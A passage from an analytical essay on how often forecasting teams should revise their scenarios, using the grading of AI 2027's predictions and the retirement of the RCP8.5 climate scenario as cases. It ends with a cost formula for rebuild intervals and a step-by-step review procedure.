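A team can also review its scenarios on fixed dates, whatever its signposts show. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, tells a detailed story about AI progress through 2027 and makes many numerical predictions. Early the next year, two of its writers graded the predictions for 2025. Their method, described in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), is to write a concrete story, wait, measure how fast reality is moving compared with the story, and speed up or slow down the forecast to match.

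They found that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. In the story, AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so they averaged within categories first to stop compute from dominating. Without that step, the median is 84%. In the story, the takeover of coding begins at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. It would begin after 32 months at 65% of the story's pace and after 25 months at 84%, so the choice of average changes the date by seven months with the same evidence. Averaging by category is sensible because they care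 more about what AI can do than about how much compute it uses.

Other choices also affected the results. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace predicted by one version of their original model, but at 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. They also found AI's effect on the speed of software research behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its early-2025 level.

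The grading updated the evidence without rescoring any drivers or changing the plot. This works if reality is following the story at a different speed, which seems roughly true, since most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. But a single multiplier can't correct a mistake about a driver. The story gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at no more than two months. A close race could change what companies and governments do, and slowing down the story doesn't account for that.

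The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts much more often than its story. It published a new version of its forecasting model on 31 December 2025, asked readers for predictions about 2026 on 17 January, and explained on 27 January how its forecasts had changed. The grading followed on 12 February. This seems right, because updating a forecast takes much less work than rewriting a story.

Fixed dates also make it harder for people to choose a convenient moment to review the evidence. The annual AI forecasting survey that Epoch AI helped analyse collects predictions for the coming year and later compares them with the results. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, people who took the survey for 2025 expected a score of 88% on a well-known coding test when the result was 81%, but underestimated the total revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. A team that looked only at whichever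 result was in the news could have concluded that AI was progressing either slower or faster than expected.

### Revising late: the climate scenarios

Climate researchers have been revising their scenarios for longer. Modelling groups around the world run the same emissions scenarios to compare their results, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on this work in its reports. Hausfather (2026) says in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the groups hold a new round every six to seven years.

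The top scenario, published in 2011 as RCP8.5, became famous and continued in the next round as SSP5-8.5. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues presented a set without it in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They call the old scenario's emissions implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. In the new top scenario, the world emits 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in the old one. Hausfather ran both through the same simple climate model and got 3.3°C of warming by 2100 for the new scenario and 4.7°C for the old one. The bottom of the range rose slightly, because emissions did not start to fall quickly in 2020 as the lowest scenarios had assumed.

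Critics say this came far too late. In *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History*, Revkin quotes the energy analyst Michael Liebreich, who argues that RCP8.5 was implausible from the start. Liebreich counted 105,000 papers in Google Scholar that mention it, including 2,290 from the first months of 2026, and thinks perhaps most of them use it inappropriately. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, adds that governments have built such scenarios into policy and regulation. He also disputes that cheap renewables and climate policy made RCP8.5 implausible, and thinks the new top scenario is also too high.

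RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) replies that this was a routine update, planned for years. Climate modellers also have good reasons to run a high scenario even if it is unlikely. A strong signal is easier to separate from natural variation, and models can't show what a world 4°C warmer would be like unless some simulations reach that temperature. Counting papers that mention RCP8.5 doesn't separate these uses from the bad ones.

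Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, take a position in between. RCP8.5 was always a worst case, near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available when researchers chose it, but many people presented it as "business as usual". The paper compares the new current-policy scenario with the average of the later no-policy scenarios instead of with RCP8.5. On this basis, about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference reflects real progress, and the rest reflects a starting point that was never likely. The split is rough because nobody can know what would have happened without climate policy, but it suggests that both explanations for the scenario's retirement are partly right.

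Researchers had plenty of warning about RCP8.5, a scenario in which coal use rises fivefold by 2100. A 2017 paper questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for that. Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. A CUSUM of the difference between actual coal use and the scenario's projection would probably have passed its limit long before 2026.

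But an alarm needn't have led to a rebuild. The worst harm came from people who used an extreme scenario as a forecast, and it would have taken almost no effort to add a prominent label saying that the scenario had become very unlikely. The scenario teams made such labelling harder by declining to attach probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline, because the existing methods depend on judgements that many researchers don't share. They do say that the scenarios at the edges will probably be less likely than those in the middle, and that the one for current policies isn't a forecast. An AI team that avoids probabilities could include similar statements, and add a dated note to any scenario that has become harder to believe.

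### The costs of revising too often

RealClimate says that updating the climate scenarios seems to take a decade, which is far too long, and that annual updates should be possible with enough funding. But users might struggle to keep up. In the last round, getting from the first scenario data to the final climate model runs took from 2015 to 2020, and researchers who study the effects on farming or flooding could start only after that. With a new set every year, two studies of the same river might use different scenarios, and a reader couldn't tell whether the scenarios explained any difference in their results.

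AI teams face a smaller version of this problem. If the wording, the scale and the panel all change, nobody can tell whether a driver has become more important. This is one weakness of the UK's 2026 revision. The previous round of climate scenarios was designed partly to allow comparison with the round before it. Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped that aim because a separate set of standard experiments is a better way to see how the models have changed. Hausfather kept both sets of scenarios comparable by using one climate model for them. A scenario team can do something similar by asking one panel to score the old and new versions of a driver in the same session.

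Frequent changes also confuse readers. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published an explanation to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. And if writers keep adjusting a scenario, it can never turn out to be wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* only because the original text was still available to compare with events.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often to rebuild. Let C be the cost of a rebuild. Suppose that changes the set doesn't allow for arrive at an average rate of λ a month, and that each costs the users d a month until the next rebuild. If the team rebuilds every T months, the average monthly cost is C/T + λdT/2, which is lowest when:

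T = √(2C/(λd))

If a rebuild takes 60 person-days, such a change arrives every 24 months on average, and each change loses users the equivalent of 10 person-days a month, the best interval between rebuilds is 17 months. If changes arrive twice as often, the interval falls to 12 months, a reduction of about 30% rather than half. The weak point is d, the monthly loss, because hardly anyone knows how much users lose by working with an outdated scenario. Still, the formula shows why a team that can rebuild with less work should do so more often, and why a subject that changes twice as fast doesn't justify rebuilding twice as often.

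A team probably needs both triggers and scheduled reviews. Triggers can improve on any fixed interval by catching a large change early, and scheduled reviews catch changes that nobody thought to watch for. However, the evidence comes from only two cases, AI and climate, and neither compares a team that used triggers with one that didn't.

### A procedure for a small team

The following procedure combines the methods above. It is a synthesis, not a validated standard, and its numbers are starting points.

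1. **On publication, save the evidence.** Keep each panellist's scores, the exact wording of the questions, the two ends of each axis and the estimated chance of each of the four combinations.
2. **Choose eight to twelve signposts.** Cover every driver in the top tier, and group signposts that share a cause. Give each one a trigger value, a data source and a named person to watch it. Then check how often it would have raised an alarm over the past two years.
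3. **Keep a log.** Once a week, one person records relevant events and the drivers they might affect. Nobody rescores anything at this point.
4. **Check the signposts every quarter.** If one group raises an alarm, update the evidence. If two groups do, or a single event may have settled a driver, go through the six tests.
5. **Let the news die down before rescoring.** Unless a decision is urgent, wait about a month after a dramatic event. Use the same panel and wording, collect the scores privately, and include two drivers that the event shouldn't have affected. If their scores move as much as the others, the change is probably noise.
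6. **Change an axis only for a large difference.** Require a gap of at least two standard errors. If it is smaller, keep the axes and add a variation to the stories.
7. **Look for missing drivers once a year.** Ask two or three people who haven't seen the list to write their own, even if no signpost has raised an alarm.
8. **Rebuild when a test requires it, and keep the old set.** Publish the reason for the change, grade the old stories against events, and ask the new panel to score a few of the old drivers in their original wording.
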